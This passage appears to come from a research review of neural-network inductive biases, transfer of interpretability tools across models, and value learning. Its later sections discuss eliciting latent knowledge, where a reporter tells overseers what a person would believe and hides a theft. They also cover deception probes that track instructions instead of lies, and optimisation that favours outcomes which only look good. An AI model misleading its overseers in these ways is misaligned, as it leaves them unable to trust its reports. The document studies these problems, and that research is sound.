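Transformers no longer showed a hierarchical preference in a better test. Wilson and Frank (2023), in *Inductive Bias Is in the Eye of the Beholder*, noticed that the training strings also fit the rule of outputting the rarest symbol in the string. In aaaabaaaa, b is both the middle symbol and the rarest. The same was true of every string in the original test, so a network that counted symbols would have appeared to follow the hierarchical rule.

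Wilson and Frank trained the same kinds of network on the same four strings and added test strings such as abaaa, where the middle symbol is a and the rarest is b. Of the transformers, 79% followed the counting rule on every test string, and none consistently followed the hierarchical one. The convolutional networks again preferred the fifth symbol, and 84% of them did so perfectly. The LSTMs followed no rule consistently, although they gave hierarchical answers more often than linear ones.

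Transformers did differ from convolutional networks, but the original experiment misidentified the rule they followed. A preference for counting is plausible in a transformer because attention averages over positions, and the majority symbol is easy to identify from an average. The mistake also shows a weakness in this method, which can distinguish only between rules that the experimenter has thought of.

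Human language is full of nested structure, so Wilson and Frank gradually made the training strings more like it. They first used 40 strings of up to 11 symbols, with all lengths equally common. The fixed-position rule no longer fit these strings, and all the architectures now favoured counting, with all 100 transformers counting perfectly. Next, they made short strings more common than long ones, as if each string came from a process that added another layer of nesting half the time and otherwise stopped. The LSTMs and convolutional networks now favoured the hierarchical rule, but 95% of the transformers still counted perfectly.

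Finally, they added brackets to mark the nesting. In the two bracketed versions of the task, 74% and 55% of convolutional networks gave the hierarchical answer every time. These networks may have used a shortcut, because the answer was now the only symbol directly between an opening and a closing bracket. The transformers still leaned towards counting, but less strongly.

The LSTMs and convolutional networks switched because the frequency of each length changed, with no new examples designed to favour the hierarchical rule. Similarly, in Wang and Murfet's work with nested brackets, strings on which two rules agreed still affected which rule a network learned.

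Wilson and Frank also found a flaw in the fourth puzzle. When 36 of the 40 symbols had already been shown with "thrice", only four remained for the test, so a network needed just four right answers to look perfectly consistent. They instead used 100 symbols and kept the test set the same size regardless of how many examples the network had seen. The networks then generalised much less consistently, and many answers followed neither of the original rules. On a richer artificial language of commands, by contrast, all the architectures applied familiar words in new combinations, but only if those words had occurred with other modifiers in training.

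### From strings to English

English questions pose a similar choice. To turn "the boy who can swim is hungry" into a question, a speaker moves the main clause's auxiliary verb, "is", to the front. A learner who had heard only simple sentences such as "the boy is hungry" might instead move the first auxiliary verb and say "can the boy who swim is hungry?" That rule depends only on word order, whereas the correct one depends on the sentence's nested structure.

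In 2020, McCoy, Frank and Linzen tested recurrent networks on question formation and verb tense. According to Kharitonov and Chaabouni, the LSTMs in that study generalised by word order, and only networks with a built-in tree structure robustly preferred the hierarchical rule. This seems to contradict the mild preference for hierarchy that LSTMs showed in the third puzzle. Kharitonov and Chaabouni attribute the difference to dropout, which switches off a random share of a network's units during training. They used a rate of 50%, compared with McCoy and colleagues' 10%, and their networks moved towards the linear rule when they lowered it. If they are right, changing an ordinary training setting can reverse a preference that seemed to come from the architecture.

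Large transformers do learn hierarchical rules of grammar. Wilson and Frank cite the models' success on tests that require sensitivity to nested structure, and consider rich training text a likely reason. Ordinary English is full of counterexamples to any rule based on which word is rarest, so a preference that persists through 40 artificial strings would have little chance of persisting through billions of sentences. This supports the view that varied data override architecture, at least when the data contain so many counterexamples to a rule.

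### A cat with an elephant's skin

For photographs, the best-known rivals are shape and texture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They showed the pictures to people and to four convolutional networks, with 16 categories to choose from. If $n_s$ answers match the shape and $n_t$ match the texture, the shape bias is

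$$\frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}.$$

People had a shape bias of 96%. The networks ranged from 17% for VGG-16 to 43% for AlexNet, with ResNet-50 at 22%.

One reason is that ImageNet leaves the choice open, since a network can do well on it with very little information about shape. A version of ResNet-50 that processes only patches nine pixels wide, which are too small to reveal the shape of most objects, was trained on ImageNet and still had the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of test pictures.

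They then replaced the texture of every ImageNet picture with the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer helped to predict the label. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had the right label among its top five guesses 79% of the time, compared with only 10% for the patch-limited network. The ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 22% to 81%. So ResNet-50 can learn to rely on either texture or shape, depending largely on the training pictures, while the patch-limited network can only rely on texture.

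In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) tested whether convolutional networks learn texture more easily than shape. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to classify ambiguous images by either shape or texture. One set contained large letters made of small copies of other letters, so shape and texture differed only in scale. Both networks learned the large letters at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed fewer examples to learn the large ones.

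The researchers traced much of the texture bias to how developers prepare training pictures. Developers usually crop each picture at random, sometimes to as little as 8% of its area, which often removes the object's outline and leaves its surface. Cropping around the centre instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 20% to 28%. With larger random crops, distorted colours, blur and noise, the bias reached 55%, and training for three times as long raised it to 62%. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 77% to 71%, so texture had been useful for the original task.

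Differences in architecture had smaller effects. Networks that did better on ImageNet generally had less texture bias, but replacing convolution with attention made no substantial difference. Hermann and colleagues also found that they could recover more information about shape from a network's later layers than its answers reflected. A network may therefore represent an object's shape and still label the object by its texture. For the natural abstractions hypothesis, such a network differs from people much less than one that lacks the concept of shape.

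### How much is architecture and how much is data?

The most successful attempt to raise shape bias imitates how human sight develops. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) started training with blurred, low-contrast pictures in weak colours, as a newborn would see them, and gradually improved the pictures to match the vision of a 25-year-old. ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 34% to as much as 90%. A gentler version reached 70% with slightly better accuracy than normal training. The method also substantially raised the shape bias of eight other architectures, including convolutional networks and vision transformers.

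These studies allow a rough comparison between changing the architecture and changing the training.

| Study | What changed | What stayed the same | Range of shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geirhos and colleagues | Architecture (four convolutional networks) | ImageNet photographs | 17% to 43% |
| Hermann and colleagues | Architecture (four convolutional networks) | ImageNet photographs, cropped at random | 11% to 28% |
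| Geirhos and colleagues | Texture of the training pictures | ResNet-50 | 22% to 81% |
| Hermann and colleagues | Cropping, distortion and length of training | ResNet-50 | 20% to 62% |
| Lu and colleagues | Gradual improvement of the pictures | ResNet-50 | 34% to 90% |

Changing the architecture moved the score by 17 to 26 percentage points. Changing the training moved it by 43 to 59, which is at least one and a half times as much and usually more than twice as much. This ratio is only a rough guide, because the researchers designed their training changes to increase shape bias, while nobody designed AlexNet or VGG-16 for that purpose. An architecture built to favour shape might move the score further.

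The order of the images also mattered. The network relied less on shape when Lu and colleagues shuffled the stages of development, which kept the same range of distortions but removed the progression from newborn to adult. Low contrast had a larger effect than blur: developing contrast sensitivity alone gave a shape bias of 73%, compared with 41% for developing sharpness alone.

Their results also cast doubt on what a high score means, because two networks can both prefer shape to texture and still differ in how well they represent an overall shape. A harder test used pictures of otherwise ordinary scenes whose layout forms an abstract shape that people can see. A ResNet-50 trained on pictures with altered textures named the hidden shape only 14% of the time, and its internal representations grouped the pictures mainly by scene. The most shape-biased of Lu and colleagues' networks named it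 36% of the time, and its representations grouped the pictures by shape.

Much larger models did not reliably have this ability. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 15% and 21%, even when prompted to look for a shape. Newer models have since superseded both, so their scores may be weak evidence about current systems.

### Was it ever texture?

Two later studies question whether images like the cat with the elephant's skin are a fair test. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the "textures" also carry colour and pieces of outline. The texture fills the background as well as the object, which gives it an advantage in any network that adds up evidence from across the picture. The people in the original experiment answered by clicking on icons showing object silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape.

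Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time instead of making two kinds conflict. Cutting a picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffling the pieces disrupts local shape, such as the outline of an ear. A smoothing filter removes much of the texture but preserves most edges. The table gives the share of normal accuracy that remained after each change.

| | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed |
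|---|---|---|
| Humans | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 62% | 87% |
| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 24% | 89% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (convolutional) | 65% | 93% |
| ViT (transformer) | 64% | 92% |
| Swin (transformer) | 71% | 91% |
| CLIP with a vision transformer | 76% | 95% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost far more performance when image pieces were shuffled than when images were smoothed, so Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relied mainly on local shape. Better training alone more than doubled the performance it retained, to match the plain vision transformer. Architecture may still matter, since EfficientNet ranked near the bottom despite a modern training method. The researchers say nobody has yet systematically separated the effects of architecture and training.

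The improvement from 28% to 62% may also be partly an artefact. Modern training often hides or mixes parts of images, which could prepare a network for a shuffled grid without making its vision more like people's. Most of the test images were also ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence, so they may not be typical of the images other networks classify easily.

Their experiment with different types of image gives cleaner evidence about the role of data. They trained ResNet-50 networks, using the same basic method, on everyday photographs, medical images and aerial views of land. The networks trained on everyday photographs relied most on shape, those trained on medical images relied more on colour, and those trained on aerial views relied more on texture. The reliance on texture makes sense because a field or a housing estate has a characteristic surface but no characteristic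 outline. A network can therefore rely on texture because it distinguishes the categories in the data, which need not mean that the network processes images in a way alien to humans.

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that people often could not recognise the borrowed textures in the original pictures. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement at chance level, people's answers scored 0.29 for textures and 0.73 for shapes. Another problem is that the shape-bias score is a ratio, so a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. When the researchers stored networks' weights at progressively lower precision, shape bias on the original test rose, even though the networks were getting worse at recognising both shapes and textures.

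Kim and colleagues replaced the mixed pictures with separate, clearer pictures of shapes and textures, and scored how highly a network ranked the right answer among all its possible labels. A standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.77 on the original test but 0.49 on theirs, which is almost exactly neutral. Among transformers, Swin and CMT recognised shapes better than the plain ViT. Both combine information from neighbouring parts of a picture before relating distant parts, so the difference seems to come from that component rather than from the transformer family as a whole. Vision transformers trained on very large collections, including one of two billion captioned pictures, all preferred shape.

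The new test has its own weakness, because it shows a network only one cue at a time. It measures whether the network can use each cue, and the researchers infer from that which cue the network would follow if the two conflicted. They also validated the test partly by checking that it gave the results they expected from various training methods. The results are good evidence that a standard ResNet-50 can recognise both shapes and textures, but weaker evidence about which cue it would follow for an image of a cat with an elephant's skin.

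### A preference that architectures share

Different architectures can also make the same choice. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) gave networks several features that each predicted the label perfectly but differed in simplicity. They measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a classifier's boundary needs to use it.

In one dataset, each example was a list of 50 numbers, each of which was a feature. For the simple feature, one class had high values and the other low values, so a single cut separated them. For each of the other 49, the two classes alternated in five bands, so separating them took four cuts. After training the networks, the researchers scrambled some of the features so that they no longer predicted the label. Scrambling all 49 complex features did not change the networks' classifications, but scrambling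 the simple one reduced their accuracy to chance. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all behaved this way. They did learn the complex features when the researchers removed the simple one.

The result held for pictures too. Each picture in a second dataset had a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle, always a zero with a car or a one with a truck. Four convolutional networks relied entirely on the digit, even though one of them could tell the cars from the trucks with 95% accuracy when given only the photographs.

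Shah and colleagues conclude that "the notion of simplicity is consistent across models". They support this with the finding that almost the same small change to the input fooled all three kinds of network trained on the lists of numbers. Huh and colleagues assume this consistency in their simplicity argument.

But the experiment was unlikely to reveal differences between architectures. The researchers applied a random rotation to each list, which mixed all 50 numbers together. Neighbouring numbers then had no special relationship and their order had no meaning, so the assumptions built into convolutional and recurrent networks were of no use. The pictures did have spatial structure, but all the networks tested on them were convolutional. Architectures may well have similar simplicity biases except when the data contain the kinds of structure they treat differently, as in the puzzles with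 strings.

A further experiment shows how strong the shared preference can be. The simple feature was reliable only 95% of the time and the complex ones were perfect, yet fully connected networks relied on the simple feature alone and got about 5% of new examples wrong. They classified at least 98% of the training examples correctly, so they had apparently memorised many of the exceptions. This makes it harder to calculate how much data it takes to overcome a bias, because a network with enough capacity can memorise the contradicting examples and keep the simple rule.

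### Which choices follow the architecture

The transformers' preference for counting is the best candidate for a choice that depends on the architecture. It persisted through every change Wilson and Frank made to the strings, including one that moved the other architectures towards the hierarchical rule. The convolutional networks' preference for a fixed position was just as consistent in two studies, but strings of different lengths were enough to rule it out. Both preferences appeared with at most 40 training examples. None of these studies increased the number and variety of strings to see when the transformers would stop counting, which would show how much evidence it takes to overcome the bias.

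Whether a network relies on shape or texture depends mainly on the training images and how developers prepare them. Architecture has a smaller and less certain effect, and particular components may account for much of it. Training time seems to matter less than the order of the images. Tripling the training time added only seven points to the shape bias in Hermann and colleagues' experiment, and Lu and colleagues' networks were already strongly shape-biased after about ten of their 150 passes through the data.

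The effect of scale is harder to isolate. The large vision transformers that favor shape also differed from the smaller networks in training data and objectives, and CLIP's similarity to people may come from learning with captions. Kharitonov and Chaabouni varied network size in the string puzzles and found that it rarely changed which rule a network favored, but their networks were far smaller than modern language models.

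If an architecture cannot compute one of the options, no training data can make the network learn it, as with the ResNet-50 that processes only patches nine pixels wide. Widely used architectures rarely have such severe limits on ordinary pictures and sentences. They more often affect how much evidence a network needs before it learns a concept, and the training data determine whether it gets that evidence.

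## What follows for interpretability and for finding human concepts in AI

Interpretability researchers build tools that read or change a network's activations, usually for one model at a time. If different networks learn many of the same concepts, researchers could move a tool to a new model instead of rebuilding it. They would still have to translate the tool, because each network encodes its concepts in its own coordinates.

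Wang and colleagues found almost no similarity between single neurons in Pythia and Mamba, although the two models' sparse autoencoder features matched nearly as well as those of two Pythia models. Matching features also lay at similar relative depths, so a feature in layer 5 of Pythia's 12 layers would most likely have its match near layer 10 of Mamba's 24. A researcher who knows where a transformer represents something therefore has some idea of where to look in a state-space model.

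### Moving a probe from one model to another

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (*Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, 2025) fitted linear maps between small and large models of the same family. When they started a larger model's autoencoder from a translated copy of the smaller model's autoencoder, training it to high accuracy took 30% to 50% less computation. Steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour when added to its activations, transferred less reliably. Vectors that make a model answer in a particular language transferred well for some languages and poorly for others.

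Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, found one reason such transfers fail. They moved tools among 11 models from five families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. One tool was a direction for correctness. For each of 50 labelled questions, they subtracted a model's average activations for the wrong answers from its activations for the right one, then averaged these differences across the questions. They scored a new answer by how far its activations point in this direction. To transfer the direction to another model, they fitted a linear map between the two models' activations on the same unlabelled text.

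They measured success by recovery,

$$R = \frac{E_{\text{carried}} - E_0}{E_{\text{native}} - E_0},$$

where $E_0$ is the target model's accuracy without the tool, $E_{\text{native}}$ its accuracy with a direction built from its own labelled examples, and $E_{\text{carried}}$ its accuracy with the imported one. On ARC, a set of science questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 52% without the tool and 78% with its own direction. An imported direction that reached 75% would have a recovery of 23/26, or 88%.

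The table shows average recovery on ARC and on TruthfulQA, whose questions have tempting false answers. It also shows how accurately an imported probe distinguishes positive from negative reviews. The models' own review probes averaged 89.5%.

| Text used to fit the map | ARC recovery | TruthfulQA recovery | Review accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems only | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| General questions | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
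| General questions plus text like the tool's | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |

The general questions included 600 from ARC, but the map was fitted on questions without answers, while the tool reads a question followed by a possible answer. Armstrong and colleagues explain this with a coverage score. If the training activations have a total squared variation of $s$ along a direction, the fitting method keeps a fraction $s/(s+\lambda)$ of the tool's component in that direction, where $\lambda$ is a penalty on large weights. Suppose a tool of length 1 has a component of 0.6 in a direction that the text covers well (fraction kept 0.99) and 0.8 in one that it barely covers (fraction kept 0.1). The components shrink to about 0.59 and 0.08, so most of the second is lost and the coverage score is 0.60.

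A failed transfer may therefore mean that the researchers fitted the map on the wrong text, not that the second model lacks the concept. Random directions did not help with either task, so the successful transfers are good evidence of corresponding structure. But all 11 models are transformers, so the experiment tested differences in family and size more than in architecture.

In *One Adapter Pair per Model*, Kim, Mun and Han (2026) obtained similar results by translating several models into one shared space. They trained probes for nine properties, such as toxicity, on four models and applied them unchanged to a fifth. A probe's AUROC is the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. The shared probes averaged an AUROC of 0.966 on the original four models and 0.959 on the fifth, while probes built separately for each of the four averaged 0.963.

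However, Kim and colleagues had first excluded models that did not align with a reference model. In a test of matching the same text across models, the models they kept scored at least 90% and the rejected ones at most 5%. The rejected models may have had different concepts, or the same concepts in a form that a linear map could not translate.

### One dictionary for several models

Researchers normally train a separate sparse autoencoder for each model, so each model gets its own dictionary of features. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary for four transformers of about a billion parameters each. Every model had its own encoder and decoder, but training pushed each feature to respond to the same text in all four. The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much of the variation in activations as separate autoencoders did.

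The researchers then froze the dictionary and added a hybrid model, Qwen3.5-2B, by training only a new encoder and decoder. Three of every four layers in this model use linear attention, which has a fixed-size memory. Its reconstructions were about 97% as good as those of its own autoencoder, compared with 98% for transformers added in the same way. In a stricter test, the original transformers determined which features were active for each piece of text. The hybrid reached 94%, and the added transformers averaged 95%.

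This is the best evidence here that a list of features can carry over to a different architecture, although it covers only one small hybrid. But knowing when a feature is active does not fully reveal what it does. Ognev and colleagues scored how features affected the models' outputs, and the scores had an average correlation of only 0.48 between models. Automatically written descriptions also clearly fitted only a minority of features, both in the shared dictionary and in the separate ones.

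A shared dictionary can also hide differences, because training rewards features that help reconstruct every model. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, addressed this by reserving part of the dictionary for each model. On artificial data, this found more of the concepts that only one model had, but it usually also produced more false alarms. When they compared Qwen3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B, they found a feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's narratives in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism in Llama. Both models are transformers, so "cross-architecture" in the title refers to model families, and the differences probably come from the training data and the developers' choices.

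### How varied current models are

Qwen 3.5 is a hybrid that mixes recurrent layers with ordinary attention. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports training sparse autoencoders on a much larger hybrid of this kind. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) cites other hybrids, including IBM's Granite 4.0, Kimi Linear, Jamba and Nemotron-H. A few developers have built diffusion language models, which revise a whole passage over several steps instead of writing it one token at a time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about the architecture of their leading models, so the full range of architectures in use is hard to judge.

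The tested models are less varied than they appear from their names. Hybrids usually keep some ordinary attention layers, and they keep the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Most of the tools above read the residual stream, so they depend on a component that all the tested models share. The training data also overlap. For example, one model in Jiralerspong and Bricken's study is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained further on the output of DeepSeek's own model.

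This overlap is convenient for interpretability, because the tools only need to work on the models people build. But when a probe trained on one hybrid also works on another trained on much the same text, the result doesn't show whether the shared concept comes from the text, the residual stream or the world.

### Where the tools have to change

In its simplest form, a linear attention layer stores its memory in a matrix $S_t$. It adds the product of each token's key and value to this matrix, then reads it with a query:

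$$S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t^\top q_t = \sum_{i \le t} (k_i^\top q_t)\, v_i.$$

The output is a weighted sum of stored values, as in ordinary attention, but the layer no longer keeps the individual keys and values. Each token adds a matrix to the memory, whereas a feature in a standard sparse autoencoder is a vector, so a researcher can't test what a token's matrix does by replacing it with a standard feature.

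Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, trained an autoencoder whose features are matrices of the required form, then tested them by replacing one addition to memory at a time with a learned feature. This kept the final predictions closer to the original than deleting the addition did in 92.4% of tested positions in a small Qwen3.5 model and 88.1% in Mamba-2. However, deletion is a weak baseline, and a test on a larger Qwen model gave chance-level results. Fewer than 1% of the features reappeared when Young retrained the autoencoder from a different random seed, so they are not yet a stable list of the concepts in a model's memory.

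Circuits also need fresh analysis when the architecture changes. According to *Who Asks, Who Answers*, ordinary attention retrieves information in hybrid models, but linear attention helps determine what it retrieves. The same computation appears with two kinds of recurrent layer, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2. Examining only the ordinary attention heads would therefore miss part of the circuit. A circuit's general outline may survive a change of architecture while its parts and their locations change, as with Mamba's induction circuit, which writes information one token late.

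### What a model knows and what people would believe

Finding a concept is harder when people can't check the answers. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI can predict what the cameras will show. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the footage will look normal, even though the AI's activations may encode the theft.

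The owners could train a reporter, a second network that reads the AI's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can supply correct answers only for situations they understand, and two different kinds of reporter would fit all of those answers. A direct translator answers from the AI's own information about the diamond, while a human simulator answers with what a person watching the footage would believe. Their answers differ when the footage is misleading, which is when the owners most need an accurate answer.

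More questions of the same kind won't distinguish the two reporters, so which one training finds depends on which is simpler for it to find. The direct translator is simple if the AI has a variable close to our concept of the diamond being in the vault. A natural latent would help, since any model that explains the relevant evidence must determine it, but the reporter might still need a long computation to extract it.

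The human simulator has to model how people draw conclusions, but this may not require a complicated reporter. An AI trained on human text may already represent what people would believe, and the reporter could use that representation directly. The problem might get worse as AIs become more capable, because the AI's concepts could become harder to translate as its model of the world grows more detailed, while human beliefs stay about as hard to predict. Christiano, Cotra and Xu wanted a method that would work even in bad cases like this, so they could not assume that the AI shared our concepts.

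Architecture could affect which reporter is simpler. Suppose the vault's lock switches between open and shut whenever someone presses a button. Its state depends on whether the number of presses is odd or even, which a recurrent network may track more easily than a transformer. A guard's belief might depend only on the last clear picture of the lock, which a transformer can easily look up. The truth might then be easier to read from the recurrent network, and the guard's belief from the transformer. This is a conjecture, but researchers could test it with artificial data.

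Linear probes for truth already have a similar problem. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes trained on Llama-3.3-70B transferred well among five types of truth. But a probe trained on another type, expectation-inverted lying, had an AUROC of about 0.28 on those five, meaning that it scored the false member of a true-false pair higher about 72% of the time. A probe trained on all the types together worked well on each of them, so the model did have a general direction for truth, which training on narrower data had failed to find.

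A probe can also score almost perfectly for the wrong reason. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), the researchers instructed models to deceive, but the models may not have done so in 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive examples. A probe on a 4-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.998 on examples where the model had lied and 0.999 on those where it had answered correctly despite the instruction, which shows that the probe had learned to detect the instruction rather than the lie.

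Moving such a probe to another model would not correct the mistake. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, used relative representations to transfer a deception probe from one model family to two others, with an average AUROC of 0.933. The average fell to 0.821 when the format of the lies also changed. The experiments used only a few dozen facts per model, and Nyoma warns that in a related test the probe may have learned to recognise the role-play instructions used to elicit lies. If two models both represent role-play, or what a person would believe, a probe for either can transfer between them. Convergence helps researchers reuse a probe, but they still have to check that it tracks the right concept.

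### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Even a perfect translator can only use concepts that people have or can learn. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, is a good test of whether people can learn a machine's concepts, because it learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. Schut and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero's network for useful concepts that human players might lack.

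They looked for directions in the activations that separated AlphaZero's preferred lines of play from worse lines it had considered. They kept the directions that were characteristic of AlphaZero's games and poorly explained by human ones. Next, they checked whether a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn each concept from example positions. Finally, four chess grandmasters attempted some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles.

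This suggests that some of AlphaZero's concepts are unfamiliar to people but can be learned from examples. Even if every strong chess network had converged on these concepts, the grandmasters would still have needed to be taught them.

The study provides less evidence about concepts that people can't learn, because the researchers discarded those that the weaker AlphaZero could not learn. The grandmasters may have learned a rule that gives the same moves as AlphaZero's concept on these puzzles but different moves elsewhere. Chess is also an unusually favourable case, because strong players can check a line by playing it through. Few people could check an AI's unfamiliar concept of a good economic policy so easily.

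### Human values under optimisation

Optimists expect a capable model to learn human values because it needs them to predict people, since values explain much of what people say and do. If a good summary of these values is a natural abstraction, developers could find it in the model and train the model to act on it, an idea known as alignment by default. Some people regard Claude Opus 3, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024, as a sign that training can already find a fairly general concept of good.

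One objection is that human morality has a more local origin than temperature. Moral instincts may be adaptations to living in large groups of cooperative primates who are mostly not close relatives, and intelligent social insects might have very different ones. "Good" may also be partly reflective in Yudkowsky's sense, because it partly describes the minds that use it. A defender can reply that instincts are different from concepts, since people understand both egoism and altruism without being wholly selfish or wholly selfless.

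The reply is persuasive for models trained on human writing, because learning what people mean by "good" helps them predict that writing. But a model can use the concept to predict people without acting on it, just as a con artist can understand honesty. And if the convergent abstraction hypothesis is right, the model's concept may match ours only with certain data and training.

The more serious worry is that a concept can match ours in ordinary cases and diverge when a system searches for the outcome that fits it best. Suppose a model judges outcomes as people do, except for one possible outcome in a million, which it wrongly rates above all the others. If it chooses from $N$ independent possibilities, the chance that they include at least one such error is

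$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^N.$$

The chance that the possibilities include an error is about 0.01% with 100 possibilities, 63% with a million, and over 99.99% with ten million. Whenever they include one, the system chooses it. Tests on ordinary outcomes would give the model the same nearly perfect score in all three cases. Real errors need not be this extreme, but image classifiers have a similar weakness, since a search over tiny changes to an image can find one that makes the classifier label an apple as a toaster.

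How much this matters depends on how people use and train the model. An imperfect concept of good may be enough for answering questions or comparing a few familiar plans. It is more dangerous if further reinforcement learning pushes the model hard towards whatever it rates highly, or if people let the model make large decisions. If the concept is natural in a strong sense, letting the model make those decisions looks safer, but there is some risk that people will retrain it away from a sound concept of good towards narrower aims of their own.

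Agreement on everyday moral questions can't settle the dispute, because both sides expect it. A better test would be to search for outcomes that a model rates extremely highly, ask people to judge them, and repeat the search with models of different architectures and training data. If people also approved of these outcomes, that would support the hopeful view. But a strong enough search may find outcomes that only look good, like the picture in front of the vault's camera, and people would need a direct translator to distinguish them from outcomes that are good.
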